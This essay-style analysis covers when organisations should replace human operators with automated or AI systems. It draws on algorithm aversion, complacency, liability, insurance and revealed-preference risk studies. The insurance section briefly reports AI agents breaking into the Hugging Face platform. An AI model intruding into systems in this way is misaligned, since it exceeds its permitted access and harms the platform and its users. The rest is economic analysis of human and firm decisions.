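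This ridership doesn't show that the survey respondents were exaggerating. Waymo's injury crash rate is less than a fifth of its human benchmark, so its cars may already be as safe as many respondents wanted. Riders may also choose the service because it is cheap, quiet or available, without knowing its crash rate. And the mileage includes only people who chose to ride. It leaves out those who refused, as well as the pedestrians and other drivers who had no say in sharing the road with the cars.

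### When it is reasonable to prefer a person

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) regard aversion as an apparent mistake when the algorithm generally does better than people at the goal in question. If nobody knows which does better, aversion may or may not be a mistake, and if people do better, it seems correct. An algorithm can also be better than most people and worse than some, as in research they cite on bail decisions, where an algorithm did better than 90% of judges but worse than the top 10%. A defendant who knew that the judge was in the top 10% would have good reason to prefer the judge's decision. Without a way to identify those judges, though, the algorithm is the better choice.

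A system can also perform well at a goal that its users do not share. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss a ride-hailing algorithm that told drivers where to wait. Drivers were less likely to follow it when its advice contradicted their own experience. But the algorithm aimed to keep the whole fleet busy rather than maximise each driver's income, so some drivers may have earned more by ignoring it. Someone who rejects a system because it serves a different goal isn't misjudging its performance.

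People sometimes have relevant information that an algorithm lacks. In one study that Sunstein and Gaffe describe, IT support staff rejected an algorithm's recommendations when they expected side effects on the company's other systems. Similarly, a patient with a rare condition could reasonably doubt a diagnostic system trained mostly on common ones, even if it was accurate on average. But people can easily overuse this argument, because they can feel that their case is unusual when nothing about it would change the answer. A patient who wants a doctor to look at an ordinary mole, for example, may not get a more accurate diagnosis.

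People may also value making the choice themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of a retiree who picks his own investments, knowing that he will probably earn less than an automated adviser would. If he is happy to accept that, he has made no error. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest telling people plainly what they lose by refusing the algorithm, since many would care less about control if it endangered their health or cost them a lot of money. The case for control is also weaker when the choice puts other people at risk, as it does when someone insists on driving instead of letting a safer automated car drive.

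The chance to appeal can matter as much as the accuracy of the first decision. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 5% of benefit claims and nobody can challenge it, while officials wrongly refuse 8% but correct half of those errors on appeal. The officials make more mistakes at first but leave only 4% of claims wrongly refused, so a claimant has good reason to prefer them. An organisation could remove that reason by letting people appeal to a human against the algorithm's decisions.

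Concern about blame can lead people to reject an algorithm or to follow it. A manager may avoid an algorithm because a failure would be hard to explain. But Sunstein and Gaffe point out that a cautious employee may follow one because departing from it seems riskier for their career, or because they can blame it if something goes wrong. That may be rational for the employee, but it is not evidence that the algorithm is good.

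Many people also feel that a human should make certain grave decisions, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial or how to treat a critically ill patient. Sunstein and Gaffe acknowledge this as a moral view, but warn that it could be very harmful if algorithms would save more lives or keep fewer people in jail. The harm from rejecting algorithms would then be greatest in the gravest decisions.

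Few of these reasons can excuse the participants in the 2015 experiments, because they wanted a larger bonus and the model used the same facts they had. A wish for control could explain why some preferred their own forecasts. But in one experiment the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and people who had watched the model were still less likely to choose it than those who had not, which looks like a real error.

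### Checking too little

People can also rely on a system too much. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Suppose one in 1,000 of a system's decisions contains an error that would cost $20,000, and a check always catches it. Each check then saves $20 on average. If a check costs $5, an operator who stops checking is complacent, even though 999 checks in 1,000 find nothing. If only one decision in 100,000 contained such an error, a check would save 20 cents on average, and skipping it would be sensible.

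Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and concluded that it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't cure it. They also described the related problem of *automation bias*, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or miss a problem because the system did not point it out. A firm therefore cannot assume that an experienced operator will catch the system's errors, especially if that operator has other work.

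The same person could show either aversion or complacency, depending on which errors they see. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. People may therefore stop using a system that makes small, frequent mistakes, even if it performs better than they do, and keep trusting one that fails rarely but disastrously until it fails. Operators of the system in the running example might easily work with it for ten years without seeing a large failure, so they could keep trusting it in this way.

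## What an organisation gains from automating and which losses it does not bear

The deployment test counts every loss in full, no matter who suffers it. A firm has less reason to count an *external loss*, which is harm to anyone other than the organisation that chose to deploy, such as drivers stuck behind a stalled taxi.

### What the firm gains

The most visible gain is lower labour cost. In the running example, the firm saves $5 million a year by paying a supplier less than it paid its operators. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the software company Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI.

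Speed matters most where the first to act wins the business, as in high-speed trading, but it also lets a firm get more work from its equipment. A crane that finishes a lift in four minutes instead of five can do 25% more lifts in an hour. Automated systems are also more consistent than people. They don't get tired on a night shift, and a firm can correct a recurring mistake at all its sites with one fix.

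Automation also makes it cheaper for an organisation to grow. A new site with human operators needs recruits and months of training, while another copy of a program costs little. But the more sites run the same program, the more work is interrupted if they all stop at once.

Fewer accidents mean fewer routine claims, which the firm notices within a year or two. When a claim does arrive, the system's records give the firm a documented procedure to show a court. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the company could report the car's speed before it braked and at impact. The records can also hurt the firm if they contain warnings that nobody acted on.

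Finally, a firm may automate to keep up with competitors. If they cut their costs and prices by automating, a firm that keeps its operators could lose customers. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this competition can leave all the firms worse off. In their model, *N* identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm an amount *s*. But the worker it replaces then spends less, which costs the industry ℓ in lost sales, and the firm itself loses only ℓ/*N* of that. If *k* measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate, the shares are:

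each firm's choice = (*s* – ℓ/*N*) / *k*

best for the firms together = (*s* – ℓ) / *k*

In their example, replacing a worker paid $100 with AI costing $30 saves the firm $70 (*s*). Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of any lost wages, so each replacement reduces spending on those products by $35 (ℓ). With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for them all. Better AI makes the problem worse because each firm automates more in the hope of taking customers from the others, and these gains cancel out when everyone automates.

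This result is theoretical, and the illustration suits a whole economy better than a single industry. Taxi drivers, for example, spend less than half their wages on taxis, so if they lose their jobs, most of the lost spending hurts other industries. Taxi companies have even less reason to consider those losses.

### Who pays for the large failure

Suppose the firm would pay only $100 million of the large failure's $500 million cost, and customers, neighbours and other businesses would bear the rest. The firm's break-even probability would then be 13 / 100, or 13% a year, while society's would still be 13 / 500, or 2.6%. If the actual probability were between 2.6% and 13%, the firm would gain by deploying and society would lose.

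If the large failure has a 5% chance of happening each year, for example, the firm loses an average of $5 million a year from its share of the damage. It still gains $8 million a year after that loss. Everyone else loses an average of $20 million a year, so society is $12 million a year worse off.

The gap also depends on who pays for ordinary accidents:

| Firm's share of ordinary accident losses | Firm's share of the large failure | Firm's break-even probability | Society's break-even probability |
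|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| All | A fifth | 13% | 2.6% |
| A fifth | A fifth | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| None | All | 1% | 2.6% |

In the last row, the firm would deploy too rarely. It would bear the whole risk of the large failure to save $5 million in running costs, while other people would receive the $8 million benefit from avoided accidents. External losses therefore push a firm towards too much automation only when the firm escapes more of the new risk than of the old one.

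Society's break-even probability of 2.6% assumes that the $5 million saving is a gain to society too, which is reasonable if the operators soon find work of similar value. If they don't, some of the saving is income they have lost. Excluding the whole saving lowers the probability to 1.6%.

### How a firm escapes part of the loss

A firm may not bear all the harm it causes, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay for all the harm they cause *judgment-proof*. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such parties take too little care and do too much of a risky activity. A firm worth $100 million that causes $500 million of harm goes bankrupt. Its owners lose the full $100 million but no more, and its victims go without the other $400 million.

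Suppose a safeguard costing $3 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the large failure from 5% to 4%. It would prevent an average of $5 million in losses a year, so it's worth having. But a firm that can lose at most $100 million would save an average of only $1 million a year, so it would not buy the safeguard.

Shavell found that the problem is smaller when firms pay only for harm caused by carelessness. If a court would consider it careless to go without the safeguard, a firm that does so faces an average liability of $5 million a year. Buying the safeguard costs $3 million and removes that liability, so the firm buys it. But the court must know which safeguards were reasonable, which is difficult if nobody understood the failure in advance. And once the firm has bought the safeguard, it pays nothing for the remaining 4% risk. It gains $10 million a year from deploying, while other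 people lose an average of $20 million.

Managers can escape losses that their firm will bear. If the yearly chance of the large failure is 5%, a manager who stays for four years has an 81% chance of leaving before it happens. By then the firm will have gained $52 million, and the manager may have earned bonuses on it. Holding back some of the bonus for several years would reduce this incentive. Other managers have an incentive to avoid the risk, since a failure could end their career while the owners keep most of the savings.

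Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the machine, even if they had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the blame they take protects the system's reputation.

National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI tool invents a critical detail in consultation notes. The doctor reads the notes but misses the error, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. The article treats this as an ordinary malpractice claim, which the doctor's professional liability insurance should cover.

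A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The assistant made the mistake, but Waymo designed the system that drove on after one wrong answer. A company that can blame an assistant has less reason to redesign its system.

### When checking costs more than automating

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that losses borne by people outside the organisation will matter more as AI improves. In their theoretical model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

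Suppose a person does a job for $40 without errors, and AI does it for $10. One AI job in 100 contains an error that causes $5,000 of harm, and the firm pays a fifth of that. Checking a job costs $35 and always catches the error.

| | Average cost to the firm | Average cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the job | $40 | $40 |
| AI does it, unchecked | $20 | $60 |
| AI does it, checked | $45 | $45 |

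The firm chooses unchecked AI, the worst option for society. It would have kept the person when the AI cost $50 a job, so the fall in price created the problem. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would keep the person even now. If the price fell to $1, a fully liable firm would use AI and check it, for $36. Weak liability therefore matters as much to the result as cheap automation.

Catalini and colleagues also expect there to be fewer good checkers, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to recognise mistakes. They warn against using AI to check AI, since both may miss the same mistakes. But an imperfect automated check may be worth having if it's cheap. How serious the problem becomes depends on how much human time such tools can save, and Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that the tools cannot save much.

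Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, describes a reason for firms to hold back. More capable AI is more useful, but firms often give it access to more data and systems, so a hacker who takes control of it can do more damage. In this model, also theoretical, a firm's profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* – *α*²/2 – [*α* / (*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* – *d*

where *α* is how widely the firm deploys AI, *d* its spending on security, *θ* the AI's capability, *μ* the organisation's readiness to use it and *λ* the severity of a breach. The term in square brackets is the chance of a breach. If the firm chooses the most profitable level of security, and *λθ* is above 1, its best level of deployment is

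*α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 – 2√(*λθ*)

as long as this is positive. Without any risk of a breach, it would be *θ* + *μ*.

With a severity of 4, a readiness of 5 and a capability of 1, the firm's best deployment is 3, half the no-risk level of 6. At a capability of 4, the best deployment falls to 2, even though the no-risk level rises to 9. Better AI has led the firm to use less of it, which Choi calls a deployment paradox. At a capability of 16, the extra productivity outweighs the extra risk, and deployment rises to 6.

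A firm that limits its use of AI may still be deploying too much, so visible caution is weak evidence that it is being cautious enough. Suppose harm to outsiders raises the true severity from 4 to 5, but the firm ignores that harm. At a capability of 4, the socially best deployment is about 1.1. The firm deploys almost twice that, which is still less than a quarter of what it would deploy if there were no risk.

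The paradox disappears if a firm can limit what its AI can access. Choi cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than the agents needed, but acknowledges that the survey does not show that access grows with capability.

### Why people stop checking

A firm that wants people to check its system has to give them a reason to. Suppose each check takes time and effort that a worker values at $5, and always catches an error if there is one. If errors occur once in 100 cases, the worker does $500 worth of checking, on average, to find one. A bonus for each caught error must therefore be at least $500 to make checking worthwhile. If errors occur once in 10,000 cases, it must be at least $50,000.

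On average, the firm pays $5 per case in both scenarios. It would have to pay much more if it could see only whether the final answer was right, because it couldn't tell a worker who checked a correct answer from one who approved it unread. To make checking worthwhile for the worker, it would have to pay an extra $500 for every correct answer in the first scenario and $50,000 in the second.

The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms may respond by delaying better AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing less reliable AI that keeps people alert. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had reached a related conclusion, that an employer who needs a worker's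 effort may invest less in making the AI reliable.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that when pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain workers' effort rises without limit as the AI's error rate, *p*, falls. If pay is proportional to the number of correct answers, that amount grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes may do better, but for a worker who cares only about average pay, the proven minimum still grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so it doubles when errors fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The proof assumes that the firm cannot fine workers, which is realistic because few could pay a $50,000 fine.

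One proposed solution is to plant known errors and pay workers for catching them. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, a bonus of $250 makes a check that costs $5 worthwhile, however rarely the AI fails. But this works only if workers cannot recognise the planted cases. The firm can also plant only errors it already knows about, so workers might learn to catch those and still miss unfamiliar ones.

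Some experimental evidence suggests that better AI makes people less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some of them with recommendations from an algorithm. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those with worse AI were more critical and improved with practice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that better-designed incentives improved the joint performance of people and AI but also made the work more mentally demanding, so people completed fewer tasks.

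People who rarely deal with failures may also lose the skill to take over. In a model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn from the AI failures they work on and forget when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share of all cases equal to

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* the rate of learning and *γ* the rate of forgetting. If learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, people must work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. At that point, the firm has saved very little labour.

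This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If they learn half as much from such a case as from a failure, the required share rises only from 15% to 17%. According to the paper, the effect remains when people learn something from correct cases, but in this example it is too small to matter much.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for claims arising from the use or development of AI. It applies to policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. Verisk, whose standard forms insurers use widely, published three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover under general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury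 arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

These exclusions might not apply to the firm in the running example. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It's unclear whether software that drives a taxi or lifts a load would meet that definition. National Law Review notes that courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

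In July 2026 Verisk's vice president of liability did not know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions. By October, AIG and Chubb were among the insurers with the option to use them, and Verisk was considering another exclusion for AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The insurance broker Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would recommend that clients look for cover elsewhere. Such pressure could limit how far the exclusions spread.

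Most existing cover is accidental. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is in policies that neither include nor exclude it explicitly. Insurers once covered cyberattacks this way too, then excluded them from general policies and sold separate cover. Some insurers already sell separate AI cover, but with low limits. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, a tenth of the cost of the large failure in the running example.

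Even a firm with insurance may not know how much its policy would pay. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, notes that an insurer could treat thousands of actions by AI agents as one event or as many. Suppose the large failure costs $5 million at each of 100 sites, and the policy pays up to $50 million per event after the firm bears the first $1 million. The insurer pays $50 million if the failure counts as one event, or $400 million if it counts as a hundred, unless the policy also has a yearly limit. If the firm must instead bear the first $10 million of each event, the insurer pays nothing for a hundred events, because each loss is below that amount.

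Insurance can also leave the cost with the victim or its insurer. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The law firm Stewarts later concluded that a victim's cyber policy may well cover such an attack. The agents' operator is less certain to be covered for its own liability, partly because claimants generally have to show that the operator did something wrong.

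### Whether reputation, insurance and regulation close the gap

A sceptic could reply that firms already have strong reasons to avoid large failures, such as protecting their reputation. Baidu lost months of business in Wuhan after the stoppage there, but the licence freeze that followed also hurt competitors whose cars had not failed.

A firm can't lose more than it is worth through damage to its reputation, either. If the firm's $100 million includes the value of its future business, losing every customer adds nothing to the $100 million it could already lose. Fear of losing their reputation therefore most restrains large, well-known companies, which are also the most able to pay damages.

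Insurance could close the gap completely if it covered the whole $500 million and its price reflected the true risk. At a 5% yearly chance of that loss, the premium would be at least $25 million, which is more than the $13 million the firm gains from automating, so the firm would not deploy the system. But a firm with only $100 million to lose would not choose to buy such a policy, because its own average loss is $5 million a year, so the law would have to require it.

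The insurer would also need to know the risk. If it believed the chance was 2%, it might charge $10 million. The firm would then deploy and gain $3 million a year, while the insurer lost an average of $15 million. Insurers often test AI systems before covering them, so they have some information that the firm may lack. But testing cannot easily reveal the chance of a rare failure shared by all sites.

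Insured firms may also become less careful, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of 300 firms whose decisions came from a language model. Insurance raised the share of firms using AI from 75% to 84% and cut the average number of bankruptcies from 4.33 to 1.33. But the simulation held moral hazard constant, so it provides little evidence about whether insured firms would take care. Wider use of AI is also a benefit only if the firms that adopt it should be using it.

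The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Regulators have more power over driverless cars, but California barred Waymo from its freeways and China froze new licences only after something had gone wrong.

A government could instead tax firms in advance for the losses they impose on others. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas evaluated, only such a tax fully corrected the excess automation in their model. For the firm in the running example, the right tax would be the yearly chance of the large failure times $400 million, or $20 million at a 5% chance. The government would have to estimate that chance. Making the firm pay after a failure requires no estimate, but works only if the firm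 has the money. Requiring $500 million of insurance before deployment would ensure that victims could be paid, but firms could comply only if insurers were willing to sell that much.

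## What deployment reveals about preferences for risk

When a firm keeps using an automated system for years, other people may take this as a sign that the risk is acceptable. Economists call a preference inferred from what people choose, rather than what they say, a *revealed preference*. Someone who pays $20 extra for a train that arrives an hour earlier reveals that the hour is worth at least $20 to them. Some writers have applied the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that because people have used cars and power stations for decades at a certain level of risk, people must find that level acceptable and should accept a new technology that is no more dangerous.

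### Starr's three patterns

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to turn this argument into numbers governments could use. He assumed that accident records show consistent patterns in the deaths a society tolerates, and that these patterns last long enough to guide later decisions. For example, he counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station, and judged nuclear plants against that figure.

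Starr plotted the risk of death per hour of exposure to an activity against the activity's benefit in dollars. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list the three patterns he reported:

- The risk that people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable.
- People accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they take them voluntarily, as skiers do, than when they have no choice.
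- The risk of dying from disease seems to be a psychological yardstick for how much other risk people accept.

If these patterns were reliable, a regulator could read an acceptable accident rate off a graph. For instance, if a driverless taxi benefited passengers and pedestrians equally, the regulator could let it expose passengers to 1,000 times as much risk as pedestrians, because only the passengers chose to ride.

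### Fitting the curves again

Otway and Cohen repeated Starr's calculations with his data and got different results. The cube rule came partly from the wages of miners, whose accident rates rose much faster than their pay. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work, not the danger. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour, the average basic pay in coal mining in 1967, and found that accident rates rose in proportion to the rest. For example, if one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another, twice as dangerous, pays $3, total pay is only 20% higher at the second mine. But pay above $2 is twice as high, as is the risk.

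The corrected figures also conflict with handbooks on pay, cited by Otway and Cohen, which indicate that danger accounts for at most 10% of a wage. Their own subtraction attributes more than 10% to danger for any mine paying more than about $2.22 an hour. They also note that larger mines generally paid more than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents, so something other than risk must have affected wages.

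The other evidence for the cube rule was a comparison of everyday activities. Otway and Cohen fitted a curve to Starr's voluntary activities and found that risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. His involuntary curve had only four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it has no benefit. For the other three (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power), risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit. Doubling the benefit would therefore make about 3.5 times the risk acceptable for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones.

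Because the slopes differ so much, no single number can describe the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. If people accepted 1,000 times as much voluntary risk as involuntary risk at one level of benefit, they would accept only about 54 times as much at twice that benefit. At about five times the benefit, they would accept equal amounts of both. Otway and Cohen warn that with so few points, moving any one of them can change the fitted curve greatly, so their own exponents are no more reliable than Starr's.

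The points can easily move depending on how benefits are valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen show that the industry's output was worth only about $100 per person, though they do not claim that either figure is correct. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold cut in the benefit cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the entire gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

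The evidence for the disease yardstick was that more people took up activities such as driving as the risk fell to near that of disease. But while participation in driving grew about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation. People may have driven more simply because they could afford cars.

Starr attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen mainly criticised readers who treated those results as laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen agree that people seem readier to accept a risk they can control or avoid. But they doubt that past statistics can show how much readier, because people respond to the risk they perceive, often with poor information, and the statistics record only the actual risk. Preferences can also change as technology changes society.

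### Asking people directly

Researchers can also ask people what risks they accept. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. Some participants rated the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and others rated the risk of death. All then judged whether each risk was acceptable, and if not, by what factor it should change.

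In *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), people judged that an activity should be safer about half the time, that its risk was about right 40% of the time, and that it could be riskier 10% of the time. This contradicts the idea that people accept a risk because they live with it. There was also little relation between how risky and how beneficial people thought an activity was, whereas a society that had already balanced the two would tolerate more risk from more useful activities.

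The survey partly supported Starr. The researchers calculated an acceptable risk for each activity by dividing its perceived risk by the factor by which people wanted to reduce it. If people gave an activity a risk score of 50 and wanted it to be five times safer, its acceptable risk was 10. Acceptable risks were somewhat higher for more beneficial activities, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups. People therefore seemed willing to accept more risk for more benefit, as Starr had assumed, but did not think society had made this trade correctly.

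Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans. People ranked the activities in nearly the same order as before, with correlations between the two surveys of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. Perceived risk and benefit were again unrelated. But this time 66% of judgments were that a risk was about right, and only 26% that it should be lower. One explanation is that many of the activities had become safer. Another is that the first survey's participants, whom Fischhoff and colleagues described as generally liberal and environmentally minded, had stricter standards than most people.

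The link between acceptable risk and benefit also disappeared in 2013, but there are reasons to doubt that result. On average, the participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but considered the risk of smoking about right, even though they rated smoking as almost twice as risky. They may have misunderstood the question, or someone may have matched answers to the wrong activities. The overall share of risks that people found acceptable is more trustworthy, because mismatching the answers would not change it.

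Both surveys also asked about nine characteristics of each risk, such as how new it was and whether people could control it. The answers mostly reflected two factors, which the researchers called dread and unknown risk. In 2013, people tended to feel more dread about activities they thought could kill many at once (a correlation of 0.68). If the losses were deaths, many people might therefore reject the deployment test's assumption that one large loss is no worse than many small ones.

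### Why economists prefer choices

Defenders of revealed preference reply that survey respondents don't bear the consequences of their answers. The participants could ask for all 30 activities to be safer without paying higher prices or giving any of them up. The instructions did remind them that safety has costs, but also described the task as "difficult, if not impossible". Despite their criticisms, Otway and Cohen accept that real decisions have the advantage of not being made under artificial laboratory conditions.

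Attitudes can also contradict behaviour. In the experiments where people were about as confident in an algorithm's forecasts as in a person's, they still mostly bet on the person. When this happens, a choice with something at stake is usually better evidence of what someone wants than a stated attitude.

In *Safety at Any Price* (1977), the economist Walter Oi takes this defence further, arguing that people can achieve any level of perceived injury risk by choosing among jobs, goods and activities that differ in danger. This applies only to perceived risk, so a worker who wrongly believes that a job is safe has not chosen the risk they face.

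*Risk Within Reason* argues that society overreacts to some risks, such as traces of cancer-causing chemicals, and does too little about others, such as driving. If so, existing risks are a poor standard for new technology, because a regulator could justify a strict rule or a lax one by choosing which existing risk to copy. But public fear may be one cause of the overreaction, in which case surveys would be a poor standard too.

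### The value of a statistical life

Economists have had more success with a narrower question, which is how much money people want in return for a small extra risk of death. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Among 10,000 workers in the riskier job, one extra death is expected each year, and together they receive an extra $10 million. That sum is the *value of a statistical life*:

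$1,000 / (1/10,000) = $10 million

The $10 million in this example adds up what many people want for accepting a small risk each. The name is misleading, because nobody has agreed to die for that sum. Governments use the figure to judge how much a safety rule's reduction in risk is worth. *Health and Safety*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian American research organisation, gives the example of a rule that reduces the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people. If they would pay $6 each for this on average, the rule is worth $6 million. In recent years, US agencies have generally used values above $10 million per death prevented.

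This value can change the result of the deployment test. Suppose one of the ten accidents the firm's operators cause each year is fatal, and the firm's estimate of $1 million per accident leaves out the value of the life lost. Adding $10 million for that death doubles the average cost of an accident to $2 million. Avoiding eight accidents is then worth $16 million a year instead of $8 million, and the break-even probability rises from 2.6% to 21 / 500, or 4.2%. This assumes that the large failure would kill nobody. Any deaths it caused would add to its cost.

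Jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so researchers have to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of skill, location and other factors. They also need accurate risk figures. *Safety at Any Price* reports data from the economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen in which guards and doorkeepers were 14 times as likely as fishermen to die in an accident. This is hard to believe, because fishing is normally considered one of the most dangerous jobs. Such errors matter because researchers calculate the value of a statistical life by dividing the extra pay by the extra risk. If the extra risk is really twice as high as the data show, the value is half the estimate.

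Workers in dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people do, so their wages may understate what others would want. Workers can only demand extra pay for dangers they know about, so the lack of a premium for a dust that causes disease 20 years later doesn't show that they accept the risk. Studies confirm that workers receive a premium for safety risks, according to the legal reference site FindLaw, but whether it is large enough is disputed, and analysts generally agree that workers get no extra pay for most health risks.

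### Four conditions

A choice is good evidence that someone accepts a risk only if they know the risk, have alternatives, bear the consequences and can reverse the choice. Few choices fully meet all four conditions.

| | Knows the risk? | Has alternatives? | Bears the consequences? | Can reverse the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger | Roughly, for flying in general | Few on long routes | Yes, except harm to others | Yes, before the next trip |
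| Factory worker | Better for accidents than for disease | Depends on local jobs | Mostly | Can leave, but cannot undo an illness |
| Shareholder | Rarely | Many | Only up to the value of the shares | Yes, by selling |
| Bystander | Rarely | Few | Yes | Made no choice |

Airline passengers come closest to revealing their own preferences for risk, because most know that flying is very safe and they bear the risk themselves. But buying a ticket reveals little about their view of a particular automated system on board. Someone who wanted to avoid Boeing's 737 MAX after its two fatal crashes, for example, first had to find out which flights used it.

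If a factory worker keeps operating a risky machine when a safer factory nearby pays only slightly less, that is a sign that the worker thinks the extra money is worth the risk. But if the factory is the only large employer in town, staying may show only that the worker thinks unemployment would be worse.

A shareholder has plenty of choice but little at stake in an accident. Suppose the firm in the running example is worth $100 million, and an investor owns $1,000 of its shares. If the large failure causes $500 million of harm, the investor's proportional part of that harm is $5,000, but they can lose only $1,000. Many investors hold shares through funds and don't know which systems their companies use. Keeping the shares therefore shows what an investor thinks the return is likely to be, but almost nothing about how much danger to other people they would accept.

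Bystanders do not choose to be exposed to the risks of driverless taxis. A pedestrian who keeps using a street after the taxis arrive probably just needs to get somewhere. Bystanders who object usually have to say so, as the Austin school district did when Waymo's cars passed its buses. Surveys and complaints are weaker evidence of preferences than an informed choice, but they may be the best available for bystanders.

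### What an organisation's choice reveals

An organisation that deploys a system usually has an alternative, since it could keep its human operators. It is less likely to meet the other three conditions. It may not know the chance of a large failure, and some of the harm may fall on outsiders.

A firm's choice may reveal only its own costs. Suppose a safeguard costs $500,000 a year and would prevent one death every ten years, which is $5 million per life saved. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the safeguard is worth buying. But if a death costs the firm only $1 million in compensation and lost work, the safeguard saves the firm an average of $100,000 a year, less than its price, and the firm will refuse it. Treating this refusal as a revealed preference would wrongly imply that a life is worth less than $5 million, when the refusal shows only that a death costs the firm less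 than that.

Workplace accidents once cost American employers so little that they developed their production methods with little regard for safety. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* reports that, in surveys from around 1900, only about half of fatal accidents at work led to any compensation, which averaged about half a year's pay. Courts usually rejected a claim if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault or had been injured by a colleague's actions. Anyone applying Starr's reasoning to the death rates of that period would have treated the effects of these legal rules as society's judgment of acceptable risk.

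Wages can make a firm take more of the harm it causes into account. FindLaw points out that an employer who leaves hazards in place can expect to pay higher wages, because workers will want compensation for the danger. But automation can weaken this pressure. A mine that replaces its miners with machines no longer has to pay them for danger, and if the machines endanger nearby residents instead, those residents can't demand higher wages from the mine in return.

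A firm also counts one benefit twice in the deployment test if its operating savings include the wage premium it no longer pays for dangerous work and its avoided accident losses include the value of the same workers' lives.

Years of continued use can be even weaker evidence than the original decision, because returning to human operators becomes harder. Suppose the firm must pay for the whole $500 million failure and learns, after dismissing its operators, that the yearly chance of failure is 3%. The system now costs it an average of $2 million a year more than human operators would. But if hiring and training new operators would cost $30 million, the firm would need 15 years to recover the expense, so it may well keep a system it would not buy today.

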